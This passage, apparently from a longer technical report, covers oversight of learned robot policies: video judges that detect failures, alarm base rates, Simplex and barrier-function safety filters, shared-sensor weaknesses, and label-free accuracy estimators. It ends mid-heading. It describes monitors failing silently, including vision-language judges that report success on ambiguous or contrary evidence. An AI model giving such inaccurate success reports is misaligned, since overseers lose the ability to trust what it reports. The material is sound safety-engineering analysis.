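In a simulator, a success rule can use contact forces to check directly whether a gripper holds an object. In a video, the difference between a fully inserted peg and one that stops just short may be a few dozen pixels. The camera angle can also mislead. In one attempt, grapes appeared to be between the gripper's jaws in one camera view, while two other views showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and output "success".

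Navasardyan and colleagues found a general bias towards reporting success when the evidence was ambiguous. In one attempt, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame, but the model's written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Longer reasoning did not seem to be the solution, since wrong answers averaged about 1,870 characters of reasoning, compared with 1,460 for right ones.

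These explanations come from an informal inspection of errors, mostly by one model. The researchers did not label every attempt by whether its outcome depended on contact, and they acknowledge that the assembly tasks may also require knowledge of the particular board or involve parts that are too small. The reason for the low assembly scores is therefore less certain than the scores themselves.

Cropping the video helped a little. One model selected the part of the image that would show the outcome, and the detector judged only that part. This raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, the best result with cropped video was 0.63. Four of the 14 sources also recorded force or sound, which could reveal contact more directly, but FailBench did not test whether these recordings help. Developers of robots whose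 outcomes depend on contact should consider adding a force sensor before looking for a better video judge.

The five models built specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all the general models except the smallest. Each also scored below the general model it was trained from, although two were almost level. One detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

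*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), a newer specialised model, shows a similar pattern. Chen trained the 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 records of robot attempts. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on 268 new attempts by the same type of robot. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots absent from its training, its AUC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model Chen started from, so the extra training did not improve the ranking of attempts in unfamiliar settings. These figures come from different attempts than FailBench's, so they do not show whether RoboJev would do better on contact. FailBench also did not include the strongest general models of late 2026, so its score of 0.77 does not establish a limit on what video judges can do.

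Developers can use simulated videos, which come with labels, to choose a judge. FailBench's detectors ranked in almost the same order on simulated and real attempts, with a correlation of 0.95. But the differences between them were smaller in simulation, so a judge that nearly matches the best one on simulated video may be clearly worse on real video.

Judging a robot while it works is different from judging a completed attempt. Park and colleagues compared their detector with a vision-language model that checked the video repeatedly during simulated runs. The model had a balanced accuracy of 71% and took 2.3 seconds per check, compared with 84% and a thousandth of a second for their detector. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage, because a single verdict of failure at any point counted as an alarm for the whole run. Even so, 2.3 seconds is too slow for the warehouse robot, which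 would travel 4.6 m in that time. A vision-language model could still report afterwards that the robot had overshot, if the camera showed the obstacle and the distance clearly.

### How many alarms are real

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, but in normal operation successes are much more common. Suppose a detector is right about 76% of failures and 76% of successes, and 5% of runs fail. In 1,000 runs, it produces these results:

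| Actual outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 38 | 12 | 50 |
| Success | 228 | 722 | 950 |
| All runs | 266 | 734 | 1,000 |

Only 38 of the 266 alarms are real, or about one in seven. At two minutes per alarm, a person needs almost nine hours to check them all. If the policy improves until only 1% of runs fail, and the detector stays the same, about one alarm in 32 is real. Staff may then start to ignore the alarms.

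Two detectors with similar balanced accuracy can differ greatly in the share of their alarms that are real. The progress probe detected 64% of failures and raised false alarms in 5% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. Under the same assumption that 5% of runs fail, it would raise about 80 alarms in 1,000 runs. Of these, 32 (40%) would be real, compared with 14% for the other detector, but the probe would miss 18 failures instead of 12. An overseer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and use the site's own failure rate to calculate the expected numbers of real and false alarms.

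An overseer who checks only the alarms can learn what share of them are real, but not how many failures the detector missed. In this example, 12 of the 734 runs without an alarm failed. A reviewer would have to examine about 61 of these runs to find one missed failure, and might overlook it if the only evidence is a video that does not show contact.

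## Limiting harm with checks that do not need the missing variable

A monitor estimates risk from observations, so it misses any hazard that does not affect them. Developers can instead enforce a limit that is safe for every value the hidden variable might have. The limit reduces performance whenever the actual value is favourable. Setting the limit requires a bound on the variable, but a bound is usually easier to establish than the value at a particular moment.

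For the warehouse robot, the hidden variable is friction and the limit is on speed. Setting the stopping distance to 1 m and solving for the speed gives

v = a × (√(0.04 + 2/a) − 0.2)

where a = 9.81 × μ is the deceleration that the floor can supply. If every floor has a friction of at least 0.1, the highest safe speed is 1.22 m/s. A robot that never exceeds it will stop within 1 m on all of those floors, whatever its policy has learned and without a friction sensor. The limit takes away 39% of the dry-floor speed, so a 50 m aisle takes 41 seconds instead of 25.

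| Lowest possible friction | Highest safe speed | Loss compared with 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2.00 m/s | None |
| 0.20 | 1.63 m/s | 19% |
| 0.10 | 1.22 m/s | 39% |
| 0.07 | 1.04 m/s | 48% |
| 0.05 | 0.90 m/s | 55% |

A trusted friction reading would let the robot regain speed. If the sensor's error never exceeds 0.1, a reading of 0.3 means the friction is at least 0.2, and the robot may drive at 1.63 m/s. Even a sensor with an error of up to 0.23 would allow full speed on dry floors. On a dry floor with a friction of 0.8, it might read 0.57, which still rules out friction below 0.34.

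The slip sensor doesn't qualify, because it misses a tenth of slippery floors. A warehouse that relied on it would accept a low probability of failure instead of a guarantee.

### The Simplex design

A fixed speed limit slows the robot unnecessarily where it has a long, clear view ahead. Engineers can make the limit depend on the situation with a design called Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, which gains the features of the first while keeping the safety of the second.

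*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have a slow program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They run the fast one first, while a small verified component prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items. If the fast program finishes on time and a quick check confirms that the list is in order, they use its result. Otherwise they use the slow program, so the output is always correct, even when the fast program fails.

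A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, since there may be no way to tell whether a command is right. Simplex checks only whether the fallback controller could still recover after the command. If it could, the robot carries out the command; otherwise, the fallback takes over. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) calls the states proven safe under the fallback the recoverable region. The fallback can be simple enough to verify because it doesn't have to do the learned controller's job, a difference that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses.

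For the warehouse robot, the fallback is to brake. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it needs 2.44 m to stop from its full speed of 2.0 m/s. If the check runs every 0.05 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.1 m between checks, so the learned controller may drive at full speed only while the sensors confirm at least 2.54 m of clear floor that nobody can step into. Near corners and gaps between shelves, where a person could appear 1 m ahead, the limit of 1.22 m/s still applies, lowered to 1.18 m/s to allow for the time between checks.

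*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a Simplex system that Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driver. The fallback was a conventional path-following program with two settings, one that recovered from more situations and one that drove faster. Before deployment, they computed the states from which each setting would provably bring the robot back to its path without letting it leave the 1 m band. On the robot, the switch predicted the result of each command and checked whether it fell within these regions, which took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 at worst.

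Tests of the switch reversed the steering commands. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one step of 0.05 seconds ahead was enough to keep the robot within the 1 m limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 m in 4,000 runs. In a more realistic simulator with sensor noise and wheel slip, which the proof left out, predicting one step ahead allowed deviations of up to 3.3 m, while predicting ten steps kept the robot within the limit. On the real robot, ten steps were not always enough. With both fallback settings in use, 3 of 43 interventions exceeded 1 m, the worst by 11 cm. Predicting 15 steps ahead kept every deviation below 0.69 m.

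They chose 12 steps for the learned controller. In three runs on an urban track, it stayed within 0.41 m of the path and needed about one brief intervention per run. Three runs are little evidence for a safety limit. The real robot's margin also came from testing rather than the proof, because the proof assumed that the wheels never slip.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch can be abrupt. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a robot trying to lift an open bag. Without a filter, the learned policy spilled the contents. A filter that took over only at the last moment prevented the spill but stopped the robot from lifting the bag.

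Control barrier functions allow smaller corrections. Engineers define a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is safe, and permit only actions that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The condition lets h fall quickly when the system is far from danger, where h is large, but does not let it fall at all at the boundary, where h is zero. A system that starts in the safe region therefore stays there. At each step, the filter replaces the policy's action with the closest one that meets the condition.

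Suppose the warehouse robot must stay at least 1 m from a shelf that is D metres ahead. Then h = D − 1, and h falls at the robot's speed v, so the condition becomes

v ≤ α × (D − 1)

With α = 0.4 per second, the robot may drive at 2.0 m/s when the shelf is 6 m away and at 1.0 m/s when it is 3.5 m away. Friction now limits the choice of α. Following this rule from 2.0 m/s requires a deceleration of up to 0.8 m/s², and a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1 allows up to 0.98 m/s². With α = 1, the rule would require 2 m/s², and the robot would slide past the limit on a slippery floor even if the filter computed every command correctly.

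The condition also assumes that the filter has the exact state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the state with an estimate x̂ whose error is at most ε, and add a margin:

A(x̂) + B(x̂) × u − ε × (L₁ + L₂ × |u|) ≥ −α × h(x̂)

Here u is the action, A is the rate at which h would change without it, and B × u is the amount the action adds to that rate. L₁ and L₂ measure how much an error in the state could alter the calculation. The margin grows in proportion to ε and can also grow with the size of the action. For the shelf, the formula reduces to v ≤ α × (D − 1 − ε). At a measured distance of 6 m, allowing for an error of up to 0.2 m lowers the limit from 2.0 to 1.92 m/s, and allowing for an error of up to 1 m lowers it to 1.6 m/s. If ε is too large, there may be no action that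 satisfies the condition.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated the Segway's position and tilt. The Segway left the safe region with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside it with the robust filter, which was set for errors of up to 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above that limit.

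The theory assumes that each measurement determines the state. This is reasonable when a camera has a full view of a Segway, but not when the state includes the friction of a floor on which the robot has not braked yet. In that case, the only valid bound on the friction covers its whole range, so the robust condition amounts to planning for the worst possible friction.

### Filters on learned robot arms

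Recent work applies barrier filters to vision-language-action models without changing their weights. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) applies one to π0.5 to keep the robot's gripper, wrist and forearm away from an object unrelated to the task. A vision-language model identifies the object, and a depth camera locates it. The filter encloses the object in an ellipsoid that moves with it.

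In simulation, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the robot disturbed the object (moved it more than 1 mm) from 66% to 27%. The share in which it completed the task without disturbing the object rose from 29% to 50%. On a real arm with the filter, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 runs and completed the task in 11. Without the filter, it touched the object in 11 of 16 runs and completed the task in 13.

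The simulator also made it possible to measure how much the missing information weakened the filter. In one test, the filter reduced disturbances from 46% to 22%. With the object's exact shape and movement, which only the simulator could supply, they fell to 18%, so better perception alone would not have removed most of the remaining failures. Agarwal lists several other departures from the theory, including that the filter approximates how the arm's links move and that it carries out the policy's original action when it finds no safe one. An overseer should look for this last behaviour in any safety filter, because it removes the protection when the situation is most constrained.

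*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. The filter builds a three-dimensional map of occupied space and computes a barrier function from the map many times a second. On a simulated benchmark with obstacles, it raised the share of runs without a collision from 23% to 91%. An earlier filter that guarded only the end of the arm reached 73%. Leaving the held object out of the calculation reduced the new filter's collision-free share to 77%.

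Task success rose from 49% to 55%, but the earlier filter reached 68%. In the tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 50% to 39%, although success without a collision rose from 21% to 38%. Some failures occurred because the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter kept the arm from touching. An overseer should therefore ask for both task success and collisions, because a robot can avoid collisions by not moving.

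### Where the bound comes from

The warehouse guarantee depends on a friction coefficient of 0.1, and developers often take such a figure from the range of floors in their simulator. On a real floor with a coefficient of 0.05, the robot would need 1.76 m to stop from 1.22 m/s, and it would drive onto that floor at the same speed as any other.

The formula also assumes level ground. When the robot drives down a ramp that drops 5 cm per metre, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity cancels about half the braking force. The robot then stops as if it were on level ground with a coefficient of 0.05, so its speed limit should be 0.90 m/s. If the simulated warehouse had no ramps, no one could have found this problem from the simulator's data.

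Bounds on sensing error have the same weakness. Dean and colleagues derive theirs from labelled examples and require enough of them near every state in the safe region, because the guarantee needs a bound at each state and a low average error is not sufficient. If the labelled examples come from simulated images, the bound may not cover glare or a dirty lens. In Agarwal's tests, placing the ellipsoid 25 mm from the correct position preserved 92% of the filter's benefit, and placing it 50 mm away preserved 73%. Exceeding the bound slightly may therefore do limited harm, but measuring that harm requires the true position.

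Lowering the assumed friction to 0.05 would give the robot more room for error but would slow it by another quarter. Alternatively, operators could measure the floors and keep the robot out of areas where friction is below the bound. They wouldn't have to track friction at every moment, but they would have to repeat the measurements after a spill or a change of floor polish.

### When stopping is not safe

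Braking is a convenient fallback for a warehouse robot, but it can also cause harm. The robot may block a fire exit, or a badly stacked load may slide off. To brake more gently, the developers can cap the deceleration at 0.98 m/s², which every floor in the assumed range can supply, rather than allow the 7.8 m/s² possible on a dry floor. The robot still stops within 1 m from 1.22 m/s, and its wheels don't lock, so the wheel sensors measure the distance correctly. However, ordinary stops then provide less information about which floors are slippery.

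Other machines cannot stop. An aircraft needs a fallback that keeps it flying, and Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. A walking robot has a similar problem because it may fall if it freezes mid-step.

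Even a suitable fallback can keep a system from finishing many of its tasks. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) paired a learned driving system with a safety layer that detects obstacles geometrically from LiDAR. They can calculate the distance at which the layer is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, and use it to set a safe maximum speed. They then made the learned system miss an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone hit it in all ten runs, and the safety layer prevented every collision. With the obstacle in the next lane, the learned system alone finished all ten routes safely, but the basic safety layer stopped the car in nine of them. Using the learned system's lane detection to judge which obstacles mattered raised the number of completed routes from one to seven.

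### Sensors shared with the policy

A check on the policy may miss the same things the policy misses. If the warehouse policy and its obstacle monitor use the same camera, one smear on the lens can hide a person from both. A mirror at the end of an aisle can also mislead both by looking like open floor. On Agarwal's real arm, one external camera supplied images to both the policy and the filter. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) goes further and uses the policy's attention to guide its safety filter. This avoids some extra components, but if the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter may guard the wrong object too.

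Bansal and colleagues analyse when a safety layer can use a learned component's output without losing its guarantee. They prove that the output must not come from a component that also feeds the obstacle detector being guarded, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and its backup. Lane detection is acceptable because the obstacle detector doesn't depend on it. But the learned system in their experiment also used LiDAR, so a failed LiDAR could affect both layers. For their guarantee, they assume that no sensor fails, which excludes this case, and that obstacles stand still.

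The remedy is an independent sensor, which helps most when its misses are unrelated to those of the policy's own sensors. Suppose the policy's camera misses one obstacle in 1,000 and a separate sensor does too. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss about one obstacle in a million. If a tenth of the camera's misses come from something that also blinds the other sensor, such as thick dust, both miss about one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as many. Adding a second camera of the same kind may therefore help little. A camera and a LiDAR can also miss the same glass door, because both rely on light, whereas an ultrasonic sensor would detect it.

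Independent sensors cost money, need calibration, and add false stops. If each of two sensors reports a nonexistent obstacle in one aisle out of 200, a robot that stops for either will stop needlessly in about one aisle out of 100. Wilkinson and colleagues used two LiDARs and two stereo cameras around a single arm, but their filter still cannot protect against an obstacle that no sensor detects or that moves too fast for the arm to avoid.

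An overseer can verify much of this design without simulator labels. According to Sha, engineers must prove that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite the faults it is meant to handle. The warehouse robot's speed limit should therefore sit in the motor controller, where the policy cannot change it. A tester can cover the policy's camera and confirm that the robot still stops for an obstacle. The overseer can also check the speed log against the 1.22 m/s limit if an independent measurement has confirmed the wheel sensors' readings. Someone must still measure the floors to confirm that none has a friction below 0.1.

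## Estimating performance across many runs without labels

A detector for single runs can warn that one robot is about to fail. A fleet manager also needs to know whether the robots fail more often this month than last, or more often at a new site than in the simulator. Counting failures requires labels, but developers have labelled data from the simulator (the source) and only unlabelled logs from the site (the target). Several methods estimate accuracy from these two datasets, but each depends on an assumption about how conditions changed.

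### One set of logs, two error rates

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no method can avoid such an assumption. Let x be what a classifier observes and y the correct answer. Suppose the developers know everything about the source and also how often each x occurs at the target. They can still determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy there only if their knowledge and assumptions leave exactly one possible P(y | x), the relation between observations and correct answers at the target.

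If only one relation is possible, averaging over the observations gives the accuracy. If two are possible, they must differ for some observations. A classifier that gives, for each of those observations, the answer that is less probable under relation 1 than under relation 2 makes more errors if relation 1 is true. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the classifier's accuracy.

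Their example has two classes and a single reading, and it is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that readings for class A follow a bell curve around 0 and readings for class B a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classes are equally common in the source. A classifier that answers "B" for any reading above 0.5 is wrong 18.8% of the time. At the target, 90% of readings come from the curve around 0 and 10% from the curve around 2. Two explanations fit:

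- **Covariate shift.** The mix of readings has changed, but each reading means what it meant before. A reading of 1, for instance, is still equally likely to be A or B. The error rate is 19.5%.
- **Label shift.** Class A has become more common, and each class still produces the same readings as before. The error rate is 0.9 × 30.9% + 0.1 × 6.7% = 28.4%.

Both explanations predict exactly the same readings, so a method that is right under one is wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say the two error rates differ for every classifier. In this symmetrical case, a classifier with its boundary at exactly 1 has an error rate of 15.9% under both explanations. For other boundaries, we cannot tell from the readings which rate is correct.

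### Two warehouses

The warehouse robot has the same problem. Suppose it drives at 2.0 m/s without testing the floor, and ordinarily brakes so gently that its wheels never slip. At one site 2% of floors are slippery, and at another 10% are. The two sites produce identical logs until the robot has to make an emergency stop. If the robot has to make one in 1 run out of 100, it overshoots in 2 of every 10,000 runs at the first site and 10 of every 10,000 at the second.

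The 100 emergency stops in those 10,000 runs do provide some evidence. With the error rates from the simulator, the slip sensor would fire in about 7 of them at the site with 2% slippery floors and in about 14 at the site with 10%. But an overseer who finds a rate of 13.5% at a new site, instead of the simulator's 6.7%, can explain it in at least three ways:

| Assumption | Slippery floors | Overshoots in 10,000 runs |
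|---|---|---|
| A firing still means a 27% chance of a slippery floor (covariate shift) | 3.8% | About 4 |
| The sensor works as before, and more floors are slippery (label shift) | 10% | 10 |
| The floors are as before, but the sensor now fires on 12% of dry ones | 2% | 2 |

Measuring the stops would settle the question, but the robot's own record of the distance is unreliable when its wheels lock.

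Adding indicators does not help if they all depend only on the observations. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested label-free warning signs on a change in P(y | x) that left the observations unchanged. Every indicator changed by exactly zero, in every time window and in both application areas. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for prediction sets, which are lists of answers meant to include the correct one at a stated rate. Without labels from the target, a method can guarantee that rate for each class under every possible change only by adding answers that may be unnecessary.

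### Reweighting and thresholded confidence

If developers assume covariate shift, they can reweight the source data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the usual method, importance weighting, which weights each labelled example by how many times as common its kind of observation is at the target as in the source. Suppose 10% of simulated runs are in dark aisles, and the robot fails in 5% of those runs and 1% of runs in bright aisles. Its overall failure rate in the simulator is 1.4%. At a site where 40% of runs are in dark aisles, the estimate is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6%. The simulator must have included every kind of aisle found at the site, because reweighting can't estimate the failure rate for a kind with no examples.

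Garg and colleagues proposed a simpler method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), which uses only the classifier's confidence in its answers:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source data that it did not train on.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of answers below it equals that error rate.
3. Report the share of target answers below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

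Suppose a classifier predicts whether the robot can stop in time, and it is wrong in 5% of 10,000 simulated cases. ATC sets the threshold just above the 500th-lowest confidence. If 12% of the classifier's answers at the warehouse fall below this threshold, ATC estimates an error rate of 12%. The estimate is still right if some answers below the threshold are correct, as long as the same number above it are wrong.

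Garg and colleagues compared ATC with several other methods on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. The "average confidence" method uses the classifier's mean confidence as the estimate of its accuracy.

| Change from source to target | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes such as a newly collected set | 6.0 | 0.8 |
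| Handwritten digits from other collections | 14.8 | 3.5 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC beat the alternatives in most of these tests, but an error of 18 points is too large for most decisions. That error occurred when the classifier was tested on new subtypes of the categories in its training data. A warehouse robot would be in the same position on a type of floor that nobody had simulated.

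A mathematical model in the same paper shows that ATC may work only under narrow conditions. The classifier relies on one feature that always reveals the class and another that is only correlated with it. ATC estimates accuracy correctly no matter how much that correlation weakens, but it overestimates accuracy if the reliable feature starts to take a narrower range of values.

### Disagreement among plausible models

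Another approach compares the predictions of different models that fit the same training data. If they agree about a new case, the data probably determined the answer, but if they disagree, the deployed model's answer may be a guess. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a monitor called D3M, which raises an alarm when accuracy has probably fallen but does not estimate accuracy.

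1. **Train.** The last layer of the network learns a probability distribution over its output scores instead of single values. Sampling from this distribution imitates a collection of plausible models, and the average prediction serves as the deployed model.
2. **Calibrate.** Developers draw a small batch of held-out source data, sample many sets of answers, and record the largest share of answers on which any set disagrees with the deployed model. They repeat this with many batches to build a baseline.
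3. **Deploy.** The monitor computes the same figure for a batch of new observations and raises an alarm if it is above, say, 90% of the baseline figures.

If conditions have not changed, this rule raises a false alarm on about 10% of batches. The device needs only the network and the stored baseline, not the training data, which matters for hospitals with confidential records.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three changes known to reduce accuracy, using settings that kept false alarms on unchanged data below 10%. The table shows how often D3M detected each change.

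| Change | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Photographs collected again by a similar procedure | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

At 50 cases, the heart disease results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs. Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement, did better in six of the nine comparisons, but it needs the training data and further training at deployment. D3M's settings also need care, because if the sampled answers are too random, it can raise an alarm on every batch, which makes its alarms useless even though it detects every change.

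A monitor should also avoid raising alarms when a change is harmless. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on records from later half-year periods. Its accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, accuracy fell clearly and D3M detected it.

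The theory behind D3M assumes that the correct answer for each observation stays the same. Even when this assumption holds, D3M can miss a loss of accuracy if the plausible models disagree no more on the new data than on the old. In theory, it then detects the loss about as rarely as it raises false alarms, and more data do not help. A more accurate original model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives fit the training data equally well.

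### Testing for a drop in accuracy

D3M treats the absence of an alarm as a sign that performance is acceptable. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) instead requires evidence that it is. The filter starts from the hypothesis that accuracy on the target is lower than on the source by more than a chosen margin m. It returns "suitable" only if the data reject this hypothesis, and "inconclusive" otherwise.

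To compute the verdict, the developers train a simple formula on labelled source data to estimate the probability that each of the classifier's answers is correct. The formula uses 12 signals from the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its two highest scores. The developers average the estimated probabilities over a labelled test set and over the unlabelled target data, then apply a standard statistical test to the difference. If the estimates are accurate, the filter wrongly returns "suitable" at most 5% of the time.

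In the largest experiment, Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 tests on a classifier of land use in satellite images, with a margin of zero. In the 8,400 tests where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, the filter never returned "suitable". It occasionally did so wrongly when the fall was smaller. When accuracy had risen by more than 3 points, it returned "suitable" in over 80% of tests. These results are strong, but the tests recombined only 46 sets of target images and three trained classifiers, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent trials would.

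The guarantee depends on the probabilities being as accurate at the target as on the source, or on the developers correcting the margin:

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target

Here δ is the amount by which the average probability exceeds the true accuracy. Suppose m is 3 points, and δ is 1 point on the test set and 4 points at the warehouse (δ_target). The corrected margin is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, so the filter should approve the site only if the estimated accuracy has not fallen. Without the correction, it could approve the site despite a real drop of up to 6 points. But δ_target is unknown without labels. Pouget and colleagues recommend collecting a few labels, though their own experiments used the uncorrected margin.

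They also say that the filter is meant for average performance, not for safety-critical uses where each case matters. One warehouse's failure rate of 0.1% is five times the other's 0.02%, but the difference is only 0.08 percentage points, so a filter with a margin of 3 points could correctly approve both sites.

### Matching the expected mix of answers

A badly degraded classifier may be confidently wrong, which defeats any method that relies on its confidence. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, instead compare the classifier's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data.

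Suppose half of the echoes in a radar's training data came from targets such as ships, and half from clutter, the unwanted echoes from waves. In rough seas, the detector gives all ten new echoes a 95% probability of being clutter. Averaging the detector's confidence gives an estimated error rate of 5%. The method of Zang and colleagues, probabilistic optimal transport (POT), assumes that half of the new echoes also come from targets. It pairs the ten outputs with five "target" labels and five "clutter" labels to minimise the total mismatch. Each "clutter" label has a mismatch of 0.05, and each "target" label has a mismatch of 0.95. The average is 0.5, so the estimated error rate is 50%, which is correct if half of the new echoes do come from targets.

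A second version, TPOT, reduces the influence of extreme mismatches by using a threshold, as ATC does for confidence. It sets the threshold on labelled source data so that the share of mismatches above it equals the error rate, then estimates the target error as the share of target mismatches above the same threshold.

A coastal radar in China made 71 recordings, each about a minute long, over three days in sea conditions from slight to rough. The researchers trained a detector on each of eight recordings and tested it on the other 70, which gave 560 estimates. They grouped the tests by true error rate and gave each group equal weight, so that the many easy cases would not hide the few bad ones. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

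| Method | Target or clutter | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| ATC, using highest confidence | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| POT | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| TPOT | 2.2 | 6.2 |

ATC was within one point on the ImageNet photographs but 27 points off here. It mostly underestimated the error rate, by the most for the worst detectors. Equal weighting makes ATC look worse than an ordinary average would, but an overseer cares most about those badly degraded cases.

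The experiment suited POT's assumption, since one radar covered the same area, including two fixed buoys, for all three days. If the share of targets changes, POT can be badly wrong. For example, if the share fell from 50% to 10%, POT would still assume that half of the echoes came from targets, and would give a perfect detector an error rate of 40%. POT can also miss errors, because a detector that mistakes as many ships for buoys as buoys for ships leaves the predicted mix unchanged. Zang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

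### Counting a video judge's verdicts

For robots that handle objects, developers can have a vision-language model judge each recorded attempt and count the failures. If they have already measured the share of failures the judge misses, they can correct the count. The correction assumes that this share stays the same, but it may change after the policy improves.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, kept the judge fixed while training raised a policy's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. They tracked one type of failure, which they call a hover. The judge accepted 31.1% of hovers as successes before training and 50.0% afterwards, because the remaining hovers were harder to recognise. Accepted hovers still fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all runs. But a developer who used the old miss rate to correct the number of hovers the judge caught after training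 would estimate that hovers occurred in 1.3% of runs, rather than the true 1.8%.

### Which violations an overseer would notice

An overseer who receives an estimated accuracy should ask which assumption it rests on, and whether the logs would reveal a violation. For the warehouse robot, the answers might be:

| Method | Assumption | Change that violates it | Visible in the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
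| Reweighting | Each kind of observation carries the same risk as before | A clear polish makes floors slippery without changing how they look | Not before a hard stop |
| ATC | The share of low-confidence answers still matches the share of wrong ones | The classifier is confidently wrong about a new kind of floor | Only if the new floor looks unusual |
| D3M | Correct answers are unchanged, and plausible models disagree more where the deployed one fails | Harder tyres grip the same floors less | Not before a hard stop |
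| Suitability filter | Estimated probabilities of being correct are as accurate as on the source | A sharper camera raises confidence but not accuracy | Yes, but it looks like an improvement |
| POT and TPOT | The mix of classes is unchanged | The site has more slippery floors, and the classifier recognises them | Yes, but it looks like a failing classifier |
| Video judge | The judge misses the same share of failures | A new policy fails in less obvious ways | No, although the logs record the change of policy |

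Developers can measure how much each violation matters while they still have the simulator. They can build simulated sites with darker aisles, more slippery floors or harder tyres, hide the labels, run each estimator, and compare its result with the true failure rate. An overseer can rerun these tests and add further changes. The tests show which changes an estimator can handle, but not which of them has happened at the warehouse.

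If several assumptions are plausible, the developers should report the result under each one. For the site where the slip sensor fires in 13.5% of emergency stops, they should report a range of 2 to 10 overshoots in 10,000 runs. To narrow that range, they need labels from the site itself, though perhaps not many. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to correct the bias in a much larger set of model-predicted labels.

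## Obtaining some ground truth after deployment

The operators cannot determine the warehouse robot's failure rate from unlabelled logs alone, so they have to measure part of what the simulator used to record. They can do this in five ways, which differ in cost, delay and the failures they tend to miss.

| Method | Main cost | Delay | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit with better instruments | A technician's time for each measurement | Minutes to hours | The floor may change before the technician arrives |
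| Instrumented test site | Equipment for one area, then little per run | Almost none | The area may differ from the other aisles |
| Outcomes that become known later | Record keeping | Days to months | Failures that leave no trace go uncounted |
| Offline reconstruction from the whole recording | Storage and computing | Hours | The robot's sensors may have missed something |
| Replay in a simulator | Building a copy of the scene | Hours to days | The simulator may be wrong |

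### Auditing floors and stops

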